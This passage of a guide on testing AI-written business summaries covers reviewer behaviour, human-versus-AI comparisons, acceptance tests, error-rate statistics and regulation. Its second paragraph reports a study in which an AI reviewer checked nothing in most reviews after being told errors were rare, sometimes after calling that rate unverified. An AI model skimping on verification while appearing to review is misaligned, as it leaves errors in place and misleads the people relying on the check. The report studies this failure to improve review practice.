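Calling an AI tool an "employee" may also affect how well people check its drafts. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered an experiment in which managers in finance and human resources review documents with planted errors. The researchers attribute the same drafts to an AI tool, a human employee or "an AI employee". According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), the managers had 20 minutes to review five documents, and the label generally made little difference. But managers whose companies include AI agents on the organisation chart caught substantially fewer mistakes when they thought an AI employee had done the work. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than the overall one. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the org chart* reports that 23% of 1,261 managers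 surveyed said their company lists AI agents on its chart.

AI reviewers can also accept drafts with too little checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures remained after review. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure afterward. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. Thornby should have its checker look up every figure, and should leave claims about the drafting model's reliability out of the prompt.

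### How well people write the same summaries

A system's failure rate is easier to judge when compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, compared AI and human summaries in January and February 2024. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that the trial used the model Llama2-70B to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The prompt asked for mentions of the regulator, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, the AI summaries scored below the human ones on every criterion, and the regulator thought the model could create more work than it saved. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports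 that the regulator's chair called the AI summaries "bland".

That trial is dated. It covered five documents and an old model, and the team had little time to improve the prompt. In newer comparisons, AI comes closer to human writers. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete, and the total scores did not differ. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. Total scores can therefore hide an important difference, in this case that clinicians would hesitate to use more of the AI summaries.

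In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists' summaries scored slightly higher overall than those by three models, though not in every category. A version of Claude Sonnet scored close to the specialists, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored significantly lower on three criteria. The specialists correctly identified the human summary in 32 of 50 attempts.

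None of these studies used board papers. Thornby can make its own comparison by having the model and a member of the finance team each summarise old quarterly papers, then giving both versions to a reviewer without saying who wrote which. If the staff version also fails to mention the end of a large contract, the company needs a better list of required facts whichever system it chooses.

### An acceptance test

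An acceptance test determines whether a system is good enough for a particular use. The limits have to be written down before the test, or people will be tempted to relax them after a disappointing result. Thornby might start by sorting its uses by how much harm an error could do. The percentages here are examples of a policy, not an industry standard.

| Use | Likely cost of an error | Condition for use |
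|---|---|---|
| Notes of a team meeting | Someone corrects them the next day | Exact tests, and those present can edit the notes |
| Weekly comments on branch sales | A branch orders the wrong stock | At most 5% of comments faulty, with weekly spot checks |
| Summary for the board | The company signs an unsuitable lease | At most 1% faulty, and a person checks every fact that could change the decision |
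| Figures for a lender | Breach of a loan agreement | Software inserts all figures, and a person checks the entire text |

For each use, the test then runs as follows:

1. Draw cases at random from real work, then add a separate group of difficult ones, such as papers with a corrected figure, a missing page or a question that they do not answer. Report the groups separately, because the difficult ones would distort the failure rate for normal work.
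2. Run the complete system, with its usual search, prompt and settings.
3. Have two people mark each output against the source without consulting each other, then discuss their differences. Even among Bao and colleagues' expert annotators, agreement in the independent round could be as low as zero, and discussion raised it considerably.
4. Count the outputs with a hallucination and the outputs that omit a required fact, and set a limit for each. One combined score would let a system pass by writing very little.
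5. Record the detector's verdicts too, so that the test measures how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

Finding no errors in a small test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If the true rate of faulty outputs is *q*, the chance of finding none in *k* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For *q* = 1% and *k* = 300, that chance is about 5%. A tester who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. Lijo gives 3/*k* as a quick approximation for this upper limit.

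| Faulty outputs found in 300 | Observed rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |

If Thornby found hallucinations in three outputs and omissions in 12, it could not say that either error rate was below 1%. It also could not reach a sample of 300 by counting 20 claims in each of 15 summaries, because errors in the same summary tend to occur together.

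The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, as the clinicians with the source document did for omissions, finding no faults in 300 cases only limits the true rate to about 2%, and Thornby would need about 600 cases with no faults found to lower that limit to 1%. Thornby can measure how many faults the reviewers catch by planting known errors in some of the drafts.

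Thornby has only about 40 past sets of quarterly papers on which to test board summaries. Even if all 40 results were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Branch reports could provide more cases, but the results would only be evidence about branch reports. Thornby cannot show statistically that its board summaries meet the 1% limit, so a person has to keep checking them in full.

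The results apply to the version tested. A new model, prompt, search setting or file converter can change them. In OpenAI's figures for missing images, for example, the failure rate rose sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Detectors also need retesting. In Pawar and colleagues' experiment, the same detection method went from slightly below chance to fairly useful when a different model wrote the summaries. Thornby should keep a labelled set of old cases for a quick comparison after each change. FaithJudge's approach could save work here. Thornby should also add some new cases each time, because otherwise staff may adjust the prompt until it works only on the old ones.

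### When a summary is not worth using

A system can pass its test and still take more time than it saves. Suppose a manager at Thornby has a two-page supplier memo that takes six minutes to read. A summary takes one minute to read and eight to check against the memo, so the manager would do better to read the memo. Reading only the summary would take five minutes less than reading the memo, but the manager might miss a condition in the second paragraph.

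With longer documents the answer depends on the cost of an error. Lijo proposes a break-even calculation:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / increase in the share of faulty results

Suppose a finance analyst needs 90 minutes to write a summary, or 60 minutes to check and correct a model's draft, so using the model saves 30 minutes. If three more summaries in every 100 go out with an error as a result, the model saves 30 / 0.03 = 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, for each extra error. An error in a branch comment probably takes less time than that to put right, so the model is worth using there. Signing a warehouse lease without knowing about the Calder Homes contract would cost far more than those hours are worth, so the analyst should write that summary. If the model's drafts also led to fewer errors, there would be no trade-off.

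Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo.

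Checking also limits how much time a better model can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished version. If a person reviews every output, even a perfect model that answers instantly makes the work at most 3.7 times faster (404 / 109). For *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 dashboard specialists, some of whom were concerned that easier production would increase the effort of validation.

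### What regulators ask, and who signs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile for generative AI in 2024, in which it calls hallucinations "confabulation". NIST advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in outputs before deployment and during use, and not to infer a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. It sets no acceptable error rate, so each organisation has to choose and defend its own.

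FINRA's rules for US brokerage firms apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms test systems for accuracy and reliability, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people review the results. The US Federal Reserve, in its 2011 guidance to banks on model risk, described "effective challenge" as critical review by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. The developer of Thornby's system should therefore not be the only person who judges its test.

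These American rules do not bind a British retailer, but its directors have a legal duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and they cannot pass that duty to software. Work from a well-known supplier also needs checking. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* reports that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after one investigation found hallucinations in up to 60% of its references.

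At Thornby, the finance director could approve the system for each use based on the test results and set a date for the next test. The person who submits each board summary signs for the figures and the facts that could change the decision, and the operations manager confirms the sentence about the delayed shipment. The signed record should include the source files, the model version, the draft, the corrections and the names of the people who checked it. If the Calder Homes contract is missing again, Thornby can use this record to find out whether the search failed to retrieve the agreement, the model left out the date, or the reviewer overlooked the gap.
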